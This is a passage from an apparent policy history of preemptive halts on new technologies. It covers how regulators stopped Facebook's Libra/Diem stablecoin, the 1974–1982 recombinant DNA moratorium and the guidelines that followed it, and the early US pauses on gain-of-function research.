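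EU governments and the European Commission adopted a similar position on December 5. The Council of the EU's *Joint Council and Commission statement on "stablecoins"* (2019) criticized some recent projects for providing too little information to judge which existing rules applied. It kept "all options" open, including measures to prevent certain global stablecoins from creating unmanageable risks. Neither the G7 statement nor the EU statement was a law, but they made clear to Facebook that launching without agreement would lead to a confrontation with most of the world's large economies at once.

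The only ordinary licensing procedure was in Switzerland. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2019), announced in September that Libra would need a payment system licence, with extra requirements for capital, liquidity and management of the reserve. To get the licence, the association, not the token's holders, had to bear all the reserve's risks and keep its returns. The association applied in April 2020 with a revised design that added tokens tied to single currencies. By then, FINMA had been in contact with more than 20 other supervisors and central banks, according to its *Libra Association* (2020).

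The association renamed itself Diem in December 2020 and withdrew its Swiss application in May 2021. The application had reached "an advanced stage", according to the Swiss regulator FINMA's *Diem withdraws licence application in Switzerland* (2021). The project was to start in the United States, with Silvergate, a small California bank with many cryptocurrency clients, issuing the dollar-only token that replaced the currency basket.

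The Silvergate plan never received approval. In October 2021 Facebook began a small trial of its wallet, by then called Novi, using another company's stablecoin. The same day, Schatz, Brown, Warren and two other senators wrote to Zuckerberg, urging Facebook to end the trial and give up Diem. Three months later Silvergate bought Diem's assets for $182 million, $50 million in cash and the rest in shares (Silvergate, 2022).

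### Why banks and card networks were the chokepoint

A stablecoin depends on conventional finance. People buy the token with ordinary money through a bank or card network, and most will eventually want to change it back. The issuer also has to hold a reserve, usually in banks. Bitcoin has no issuer or reserve, so officials who dislike it have no equivalent organization to pressure.

The companies that provide these services also have far more to lose than a new currency could earn them. Federal examiners continually inspect American banks, grade their management confidentially, and rule on their requests to merge or expand. If a bank's supervisor dislikes one product, the rest of the bank's business may suffer. The senators used the same reasoning with the payment companies. Libra was a speculative side project for Visa, while "all payment activities" covered nearly everything it did.

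Facebook added to its own difficulties in October 2019, when Zuckerberg promised a House committee that the company would not help launch Libra anywhere in the world "unless all U.S. regulators approve it". Several agencies share responsibility for American finance, so the promise gave each of them a veto that no statute had provided. Marcus later cited Novi's licences from nearly every state as proof that the wallet was ready. In 2021 the five senators reminded Zuckerberg of his promise and replied that state licences were not the same as the approval of all US regulators (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2021).

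Libra's partners were so exposed to regulatory pressure, and its promise was so broad, that officials could stop the project by withholding approval, without a formal ban. A ban would have required a new law, or an agency willing to defend in court its claim that existing statutes covered a new kind of money.

### Competing accounts of the end

Marcus said at a 2022 conference that Diem "was killed for political reasons", according to Ledger Insights' *David Marcus slams regulators for politicizing Libra stablecoin*. In a 2024 post on X, he wrote that Diem had answered every regulatory concern by 2021 and that Powell was ready to allow a limited launch. By his account, Janet Yellen, who had become Treasury Secretary that year, then told Powell that letting it proceed would be "political suicide" and that she would not back him. Soon afterwards, Marcus wrote, the Federal Reserve arranged calls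 with the participating banks, and its general counsel read each of them a statement that the Fed could not stop them from launching but was not comfortable with their doing so.

Marcus's claims are not equally credible. He did not hear the conversation between Yellen and Powell, and told readers to take it "with a grain of salt", as Ledger Insights reports. The calls to banks are more credible, because several banks would have received them and the story fits Diem's closing statement about its talks with federal regulators. The claim that Diem had resolved every concern is the weakest. Marcus ran the project, and the five senators wrote in October 2021 that Facebook had still not satisfactorily explained how Diem would prevent criminal use. DL News places the post among a growing number of complaints from cryptocurrency founders that the government had pressed banks to drop them, so it reached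 readers who were already inclined to believe it.

Warren points to broader causes. Her 2026 letter describes "overwhelming bipartisan and international opposition" to Libra, citing Hannah Murphy and Kiran Stacey's March 2022 reconstruction of the project's failure in the Financial Times. The two accounts are compatible, since widespread opposition would explain why Yellen called approval political suicide, if she did. A political motive also doesn't rule out a financial one. Whether a company with billions of users should issue money is partly a political question, and it is appropriate for a Treasury Secretary to have a view on it. The better complaint is that she did not have to give her reasons in public.

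### Whether any design would have passed

Officials argued from similar products, and nobody had to show that Libra itself would cause harm. Powell compared stablecoins to money market funds and bank deposits. Michael Hsu, the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, compared them to the short-term lending markets whose collapse set off the 2008 financial crisis. These comparisons were reasonable evidence about a stablecoin of that size, but they didn't account for the safeguards Diem had built, which included a ban on anonymous transactions.

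The burden of proof therefore fell on Facebook, and the standard it had to meet differed from one authority to another. FINMA's was the most definite, because it set requirements a company could act on, such as raising capital or rewriting the terms of a reserve. Diem's application had reached an advanced stage when it was withdrawn, but FINMA never ruled on it, so no one can say it would have been approved.

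The G7's standard was harder to meet. Ministers wanted risks "adequately addressed" but did not name anyone to decide when that had happened. They added that governments would have to consider monetary sovereignty "beyond regulation", a concern that a company cannot resolve by complying with rules. Tying the token to the dollar eased this concern for the United States, since a popular dollar token spreads the use of American money, but it may have worsened it for countries that worry about their citizens abandoning the local currency.

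Some objections were to Facebook's involvement, so no redesign could remove them. The five senators wrote that Facebook "cannot be trusted to manage a payment system". In November 2021 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the heads of the main US financial agencies, urged Congress to limit ties between stablecoin issuers and commercial companies. Diem said the group's report had validated many of its core design features, which may be true, but the report also recommended against the kind of relationship Diem had with Facebook. By late 2021, a similar token from a bank with no link to Facebook would probably have had a better chance, and further compliance by Diem would probably not have helped.

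### No order to appeal

Unlike a drug company that the FDA turns down, Diem got neither a list of deficiencies nor the chance of a hearing. If Marcus is right about the calls, the Fed told the banks that it could not stop them, which left nothing for a court to overturn. A bank could have ignored the message, but none wanted to risk its supervisor's response. Informal pressure also removes a check on officials, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether they acted for a good reason, a bad one or a grudge.

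Informal pressure has advantages when no rules exist. Libra could have reached hundreds of millions of people within months, while Congress needed six years to pass a law on stablecoins. If regulators had acted only under formal powers, they would have had to let the currency launch and then try to unwind it. A private warning is also easier to withdraw than a statute if it proves mistaken.

That defence is stronger for the first months than for the last. By 2021 regulators had studied the project for two years and could have published the requirements for a dollar stablecoin, or said openly that Facebook was the wrong owner. Diem would then have known whether to keep spending money on redesigns. Because officials never said what would end the pressure, it could also lapse without anyone finding that the danger had passed. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, began looking at stablecoins again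 in 2025, under an administration friendlier to cryptocurrency.

### What Congress wrote down in 2025

In July 2025, the U.S. Congress settled part of the question with the *GENIUS Act* (2025), which allows only approved issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. Anyone who knowingly takes part in unapproved issuing faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as bank deposits or Treasury bills close to maturity, for every dollar of tokens, and must be able to freeze tokens when a court or agency lawfully orders it.

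One provision might have been written with Libra in mind. A public company whose main business is not finance may not issue a stablecoin, directly or through a subsidiary it controls, without a unanimous vote of a three-member committee. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other members are the heads of the Federal Reserve and of the agency that insures bank deposits, although the Fed's chair may delegate the seat. The committee has to find that the company:

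- poses no material risk to the banking system, to financial stability or to the deposit insurance fund;
- will not use people's transaction data to target advertising, sell the data, or share it with outside firms, unless they consent;
- will not make customers buy its other products in order to use the stablecoin.

The committee normally acts by a two-thirds vote, so Congress deliberately made this case harder. Any one member can still block a company, as Marcus believes Yellen did, but must now do so by voting on listed findings, which a company can prepare for. "Material risk" is still a matter of judgement, though, and a member who dislikes the applicant could probably find one.

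Critics disagree about how much the provision stops. Before the bill passed, Warren and Blumenthal (2025) wrote to Meta that the bill would let large technology companies issue their own stablecoins. Warren has since called its treatment of these companies a "major loophole", according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The restriction covers public companies and foreign ones, so it appears not to cover privately held American technology firms. Banks also want a strict reading, partly because technology companies would compete with them. The Financial Services Forum and other trade groups have asked regulators to interpret the provision in line with the long American tradition of separating banking from commerce.

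The committee has not finished its procedures. It also reviews whether state stablecoin rules are close enough to the federal ones, and ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations* (2026) reports that in July four bankers' associations asked it to adopt formal, transparent rules before it begins deciding those cases. Without such rules, a company applying under the Libra provision could face a milder version of Diem's problem, because it would know the required findings but have no settled way to show that it meets them.

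### Meta returns with other firms' coins

Meta has not tested the provision. When Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked in June 2025, Meta said it had no plans to issue a stablecoin. In April 2026 it began paying some creators in Colombia and the Philippines in USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the American company Circle. According to Kubinec and Weiss (2026), in *Meta quietly rolls out stablecoin payments*, creators enter the address of a wallet they hold elsewhere, and Meta does not convert the coins into local money. Stripe, one of the companies that left Libra in 2019, handles some of the tax reporting. An executive at one of the networks that carry the payments expected the service to reach more than 160 countries by the end of the year. The sums could be large, since Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, according to Ledger Insights' *Meta starts supporting stablecoin creator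 payouts*.

By August advertisers could also pay Meta in USDC. An outside payment firm converts the coins and passes ordinary money to Meta, which told Hutchinson that it "does not issue, sell or custody stablecoins". Meta therefore does not control the currency or the reserve, the two features of Libra that central banks had objected to most. In that sense the stop has lasted, although the pressure that caused it has ended.

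Fears about data and market power are less settled. The GENIUS Act limits the use of data for advertising, but only as a condition for companies that want to issue a coin. Meta only uses one, so the limits do not appear to bind it. Warren raised this gap in her letter, asking whether Meta would share in a coin issuer's profits, favour one coin over other ways to pay, or let people keep money in its own wallet. With more than 3.5 billion daily users, Meta could influence which coin people adopt without issuing one.

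### Whether the stop prevented harm

Because no country allowed Libra, the only evidence of whether stopping it did harm is indirect, from later events involving other stablecoins. The failure of TerraUSD, a stablecoin without a conventional reserve, wiped out tens of billions of dollars in May 2022. Ledger Insights asked whether people would have speculated on it if a properly backed coin like Diem had been available. If some would have chosen Diem instead, stopping it did real harm, but probably not much. Many of TerraUSD's buyers wanted the interest of nearly 20 percent that an associated lending service offered, and a cautious dollar token would have paid far less.

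The fate of Silvergate, the bank chosen to issue Diem, suggests that regulators had reason to worry. Its cryptocurrency clients withdrew billions of dollars after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in March 2023 it announced that it would close. It repaid its depositors in full, and a successful Diem might have given it steadier business. But if the bank had failed anyway, regulators would have had to deal with the failure of a bank that also issued Facebook's currency.

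Days later USDC, the coin Meta now uses, briefly fell below 90 cents. Its issuer, Circle, had $3.3 billion of the coin's reserve in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed, and holders rushed to sell. The price recovered after the US government guaranteed all of that bank's deposits. USDC's reserve was much like the one Diem planned, but USDC had far fewer users than Facebook could have brought to its own coin.

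## Recombinant DNA, from voluntary halt to funding rules

The scientists working on recombinant DNA called for the halt themselves, whereas officials from outside those industries stopped thalidomide and Libra. The halt lasted seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975, before the US government replaced it with rules enforced through research grants.

### What the scientists feared

To make recombinant DNA, scientists usually start with plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria carry besides their main chromosome. In the early 1970s researchers learned to cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, splice in DNA from another species and put the loop back into a bacterium. Whenever the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own, so researchers soon have enough to study. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*,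 notes that the inserted piece usually adds less than a thousandth to the bacterium's DNA, so the modified organism is still almost entirely bacterial.

The worry was that the bacteria might spread. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed this part of the work that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson had become director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975.

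Scientists had some reassuring evidence about SV40, a virus that had contaminated early polio vaccines. The evidence available in 1973 on several million recipients suggested no change in cancer rates. But it concerned the virus itself, and nobody knew what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told colleagues that he could splice together DNA from different sources. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the problem, and to publish the letter. Singer and Söll wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public,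 but they did not ask anyone to stop the research.

### A request to defer two kinds of experiment

The Academy gave the job to Berg, who met six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. By then researchers elsewhere were asking for plasmids for similar work. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked".

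In July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

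The scientists who called for the halt admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would prevent some worthwhile research. They asked researchers to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or until there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Research could therefore restart before anyone knew whether the danger was real, as long as laboratories could contain the organisms.

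The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Nobody inspected laboratories for compliance, but the field was small and its members depended on one another for materials, so a laboratory that ignored the request to stop would probably have had trouble hiding it.

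### Asilomar ends the halt

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries attended, and Berg chose the final list. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they published nothing about the meeting until it ended.

The scientists disagreed sharply. A working group on plasmids proposed a detailed system of restrictions, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, responded by calling for the halt to end without such rules. The group on animal viruses thought existing precautions for tumour viruses would mostly be enough. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted safer host organisms first, and the next day the group moved towards his position. To break the deadlock, Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, promoted the use of bacteria and viruses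 so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and on the last morning the participants agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final text, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, who objected to supporting something without seeing its wording.

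The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that containment, the barriers that keep organisms in, match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions would start strict and change as knowledge improved. The statement recommended that scientists still put off work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. The day after the meeting, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

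The halt thus ended by the second of the two routes in Berg's letter. The scientists acknowledged that they knew little more about the hazards than they had in July, but believed they could contain them. Most of the people who decided this was enough wanted to resume their research.

### How the rules matched containment to risk

NIH issued its permanent guidelines on June 23, 1976, and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that every permitted experiment needed specified levels of both physical and biological containment, so that one could make up for a failure in the other.

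There were four levels of physical containment. P1 required ordinary good laboratory practice in microbiology. P2 added equipment such as safety cabinets. P3 required a laboratory with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed inwards. P4 required an isolated facility of the kind built for the most dangerous germs, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

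The biological levels ranked hosts by how weak they were. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid further and show in laboratory tests that no more than one in a hundred million bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA outside special conditions. EK3 required tests in animals or people to show the same result.

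The main table of the guidelines covered "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist chops up all the DNA of an organism and inserts the fragments without knowing which genes they contain. Some of the requirements in Singer's summary, with the rule for animal viruses added, were:

| Source of the inserted DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
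| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds and most mammals | P3 and EK2 |
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The reason was that DNA from close relatives of humans was more likely to carry viruses or genes that could affect people. If a researcher purified a fragment to 99 percent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement dropped by one step. Even a permitted experiment could be almost impossible to carry out. In January 1977 NIH had not certified any EK3 system, so shotgun work on human DNA needed a P4 laboratory, and few of those existed.

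The rules forbade six kinds of experiment. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or from certain tumour viruses, and could not clone genes for potent toxins such as botulinum. They could not make plant diseases more virulent, or spread drug resistance to microbes that would not acquire it naturally if that could undermine a treatment. They could not, without special permission, grow more than ten litres of anything known to make a harmful product. They also could not release modified organisms into the environment, a rule that later led to a court case over an outdoor test of modified bacteria.

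### Grant money and its limits

NIH needed no new law for this because it could already attach conditions to its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazard of each experiment and certify that the right facilities existed. The university had to set up a committee to check the facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers looked at both the hazard estimate and the certification. NIH sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors, and other federal funders, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, applied them to their own researchers.

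The need to act quickly also favoured a funding rule. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that by 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar, while opponents in several towns threatened local bans. He therefore issued the guidelines before NIH had finished the environmental impact statement that federal law seemed to require. This left NIH open to legal challenge, and two lawsuits followed in 1977.

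According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also regulate it. His objection applies to funding rules in general, because a funder has strong control over researchers but also wants their work to succeed.

The best-known breach happened at UCSF in early 1977, when a team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a new plasmid that NIH's advisory committee had endorsed but its director had not yet certified. When the scientists realised the mistake, they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid. They announced their success in May. The public first learned of the breach in September, when *Science* reported it, and a Senate subcommittee questioned those involved in November. The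 team does not appear to have lost any funding. Fredrickson's history of the guidelines does not mention the episode.

The physical danger was probably negligible, since NIH certified the same plasmid a few months later. But a prominent laboratory competing with others had used unapproved material, and outsiders learned of it months later from a journalist. The system relied on researchers to report themselves, which only partly worked, and NIH was reluctant to punish scientists who had corrected their own mistake.

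A larger gap was private industry, which did not need the grants, so NIH had no power over a company that refused to follow the guidelines. In 1980 NIH formally added a voluntary compliance scheme that let companies register experiments without losing trade secrets. Talbot reported in 1983 that 51 companies had registered their safety committees. Companies had also asked permission to exceed the ten-litre limit when making insulin, growth hormone and other products. They had reasons to cooperate, since an accident outside the guidelines would have been hard to defend in court and would have revived calls for a law.

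### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, found a way to cover private companies. In June 1976, as NIH released its guidelines, the city council held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. Time reported that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, an old adversary of Harvard, warned that something like a Frankenstein could crawl out of the laboratory. On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work needing P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, a report by Science for the People, a group of radical scientists critical of the research. Harvard and MIT agreed to the moratorium, and the council later extended it by three months.

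The council also wanted a review board. The city manager explained to the council why he had not appointed experts (Sullivan, 1976). He thought a mixture of supporters and opponents would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. Scientists would be no better, he thought, because they were the ones who disagreed and most already had fixed opinions. He chose eight residents and the city's health commissioner. The residents included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a structural engineer, a nurse, a hospital nun and a doctor certified in infectious diseases.

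None of the board's members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand, Talbot writes, and they heard more than 75 hours of testimony. Their report recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* quotes praise from George Wald, a leading opponent of the research, and reports that Matthew Meselson, who supported it, also admired the board's work.

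On February 7, 1977, the Cambridge City Council voted 9 to 0 to pass its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), with support even from Vellucci, who had wanted a ban. The ordinance required every P3 experiment to use weakened EK2 hosts and banned more hazardous experiments. Laboratories had to test their organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in workers' intestines. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories.

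Unlike the national system, the ordinance applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever funded them. If NIH later lowered the containment level required for an experiment, a city committee also had to approve the change before Cambridge laboratories could adopt it. The council assumed that national rules would loosen and did not want the city's rules to loosen automatically with them.

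When companies began planning to manufacture with the technique, the council revived the review board to study the question (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The council extended its rules a year later, and Councillor Sandra Graham insisted that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves" (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). The rules did not drive the industry away, and in 2026 Cambridge Day credited the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. Predictable local rules may well have helped, but companies also had an obvious reason to settle next to MIT and Harvard.

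### Why Congress passed nothing

A federal law would have closed the industry gap nationwide. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only legislation could extend the guidelines to all American research, and members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills. Some would have halted the research pending a risk assessment, and others would have licensed researchers and laboratories. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that two major bills, one in each chamber, got through committee. Neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

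One reason was that some supporters wanted a federal law to override stricter local rules in places such as Cambridge, while others refused to accept a law that did. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill in April 1977 and then rewrote it radically, which lost it support among those who had wanted only to extend the existing guidelines.

Scientists also organised against the bills, and those who had asked for the first halt became the main lobby against them. Many scientists had paid little attention until February 1977, when NIH invited leading researchers to hear passages from the proposed laws, including those setting heavy penalties. Fredrickson writes that they soon made strong appeals to Congress and that legislators' enthusiasm for the bills cooled over the next two years.

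Their lobbying worked partly because the evidence was changing. In the summer of 1977 they could tell Congress that specialists no longer thought the standard laboratory bacterium could cause an epidemic. A 1980 bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work also failed to pass.

### How evidence loosened the rules

The change of mind began at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Some specialists already knew part of this. Two British bacteriologists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the participants had moved on too quickly to absorb it. Fredrickson conceded that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have involved infection experts much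 earlier.

The rules did not change for another eighteen months. NIH had promised to revise the guidelines frequently but had not set out a procedure for doing so. Its advisory committee published a draft in September 1977. This was followed by a public hearing, further meetings on viruses and plant diseases, a second draft and another hearing. Environmental groups pressed for more procedure at each stage. The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They generally lowered containment requirements and exempted the safest experiments. They also put people from outside the sciences on the national committee and members of the public on the local ones, and set out a procedure for future changes. Revisions then followed roughly every three months.

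Meanwhile Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, ran the most direct test of the original fear. They used polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice but does not appear to infect people. Infected mice make antibodies, so even a mild infection is easy to detect. They inserted all the virus's genes into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. If a gut bacterium could deliver a virus to an animal, this experiment had a good chance of detecting it.

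Feeding mice the live bacteria did not infect them. When the team injected purified recombinant material carrying two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, some mice became infected, but the material was far less infectious than the virus itself. Putting the viral DNA into bacteria had therefore made it less dangerous, at least for this virus and this host. The results appeared in *Science* in 1979, after the first major revision of the rules, so they supported the loosening more than they caused it.

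The safety rules and a lawsuit both hindered this safety test. Because the experiment used animal-virus DNA, the team had to work at the highest containment level. Opponents sued to block the study in May 1977, and a federal court did not reject their request until March 1978.

Susan Wright, a historian of science, has argued that politics shaped the tests. Grist, an environmental magazine, draws on her work to describe a planning meeting at which one scientist said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Participants worried that testing known disease organisms would look bad, although one conceded that it made more scientific sense. Grist adds that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that no major journal published this. The claim about publication seems inconsistent with the record, since the polyoma team reported its work on mice and hamsters in *Science*, including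 the positive findings. Wright's point about the choice of organism is stronger, because tests on a weakened strain justify relaxing the rules for that strain but provide less evidence about experiments with hardier bacteria.

NIH mostly respected that distinction. Johnson's account of the later steps begins in January 1980, when the agency lowered containment for some K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify only their local committee. In November it lowered requirements for more hosts. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 work, about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA research, and work in a few other hosts. In spring 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell had proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH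 funding and kept advance review for some experiments.

### Good management or a needless scare

On the favourable reading, scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, halted the most worrying experiments for only seven months, resumed work under containment and removed the containment requirements as evidence accumulated. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without demonstrating any hazard. Containment could explain the lack of a demonstrated hazard in the early years, but less easily after 1981, when the guidelines no longer covered most of the work. The evidence that the fear was excessive, at least for K-12, is therefore stronger than for most preemptive stops.

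The same evidence supports the critics who say that the scientists frightened the public over nothing. Watson had turned against the restrictions by 1975. Fredrickson, who by one estimate spent between a third and half of his working hours on the controversy from 1976 to 1978, allowed that people might someday regard it as a "social aberration". He still thought the pause was right, because he considered uncertainty about a risk a good reason for caution. That seems a fair judgement of the 1974 letter. The eighteen months it took to change the rules after Falmouth are harder to defend, because the uncertainty had shrunk by then.

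Other critics think the scientists kept too much control. In an open letter circulated at Asilomar, Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and asked for the halt to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. Berg's invitation list also limited the questions that came up. Participants debated how to keep organisms inside a laboratory, and left aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people.

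The Cambridge board weakens the usual defence of that choice, which is that outsiders could not have understood the science. Its members learned enough in a few months to reach a conclusion close to that of NIH, and the city, which had nearly banned the research, then consented to it. But the board was reviewing rules that specialists had already written. Nobody tested whether a lay panel could have designed the containment system.

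The fiftieth anniversary revived these arguments. In February 2025 about 300 people, including ethicists, social scientists and artists as well as biologists, met at Asilomar for a conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The agenda included biological weapons, and participants also discussed mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such organisms, had warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They urged that nobody make them without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Berg and his colleagues had been willing to resume once they had adequate barriers. The 2024 group doubted that any barrier would be reliable enough, so it made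 going ahead depend on evidence about the organisms themselves.

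## Funding pauses on gain-of-function research

Virologists halted some of their own work on bird flu in 2012. The US government imposed halts on dangerous-pathogen research in 2014 and 2025, using the same power over grants that let NIH control recombinant DNA research. The 2025 halt has probably not ended.

### What the term covers

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe so that it gains a new ability or improves an existing one. The U.S. Government (2014) defined it as any change that gives a biological agent "new or enhanced activity", which taken literally would include making a vaccine strain grow faster. Regulators worry about the much smaller group of experiments that could help a germ spread among people or make them sicker. Scientists do this work to learn which changes to watch for in wild strains and to help design vaccines. They disagree about which experiments are worrying,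 partly because nobody can be sure beforehand what a change will do. The argument over the origin of COVID-19 has also made the term an accusation, which gives people a reason to define it more broadly or narrowly. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* argues that better safety rules depend on saying more precisely which experiments raise concern.

Each new rule has drawn the boundary in a different place:

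| Rule | Work it covered |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, 2012 | Research leading to H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread more easily among mammals |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Research expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air |
| Review framework, 2017 | Research expected to enhance a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness |
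| Policy of 2024 | Research open to dangerous misuse, and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential |
| Executive order, 2025 | Research on any infectious agent or toxin that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as drug resistance, and could have significant consequences for society |
| Policy of 2026 | Much the same outcomes, plus research with a "substantial risk" of producing them, in agents that harm people, animals or plants |

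### The flu researchers' pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Both teams had made viruses that spread among mammals, to learn which genetic changes allowed this so that health officials could look for them in wild strains. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the teams to delay publication while it considered whether the details could help someone make a weapon. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research on such grounds after submission.

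In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research on modified H5N1 viruses. They defended their work but acknowledged an "intense public debate". According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause by almost eight months, after which three of the leading researchers called for work to resume. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that the pause formally ended on January 23, 2013, when 40 scientists published a letter supporting a restart in countries that had dealt with the safety questions. The researchers had set no test for ending the pause, and they decided for themselves which countries were ready.

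The American government had not ordered this pause. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, told Science News (*H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*) that "the government doesn't have a moratorium". But NIH was still writing its funding rules, so Kawaoka and others who depended on American grants could not restart. Fouchier could, because he also had funding from elsewhere. He told the American radio station WFDD that his laboratory would need weeks, not months. Asked about going ahead without the field's largest funder, he wondered whether the United States would have waited for the Netherlands. For a short time, a voluntary pause across the leading laboratories in several countries became an official one that covered only researchers who depended on American funding.

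### The 2014 pause and its slow ending

The next halt followed accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have breathed in live anthrax, the agency had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Although none of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, they raised doubts about how carefully good laboratories handle dangerous germs, and NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* cited them as the reason for reassessing which work was worth the risk.

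On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 NIH projects. An agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let roughly half the projects continue.

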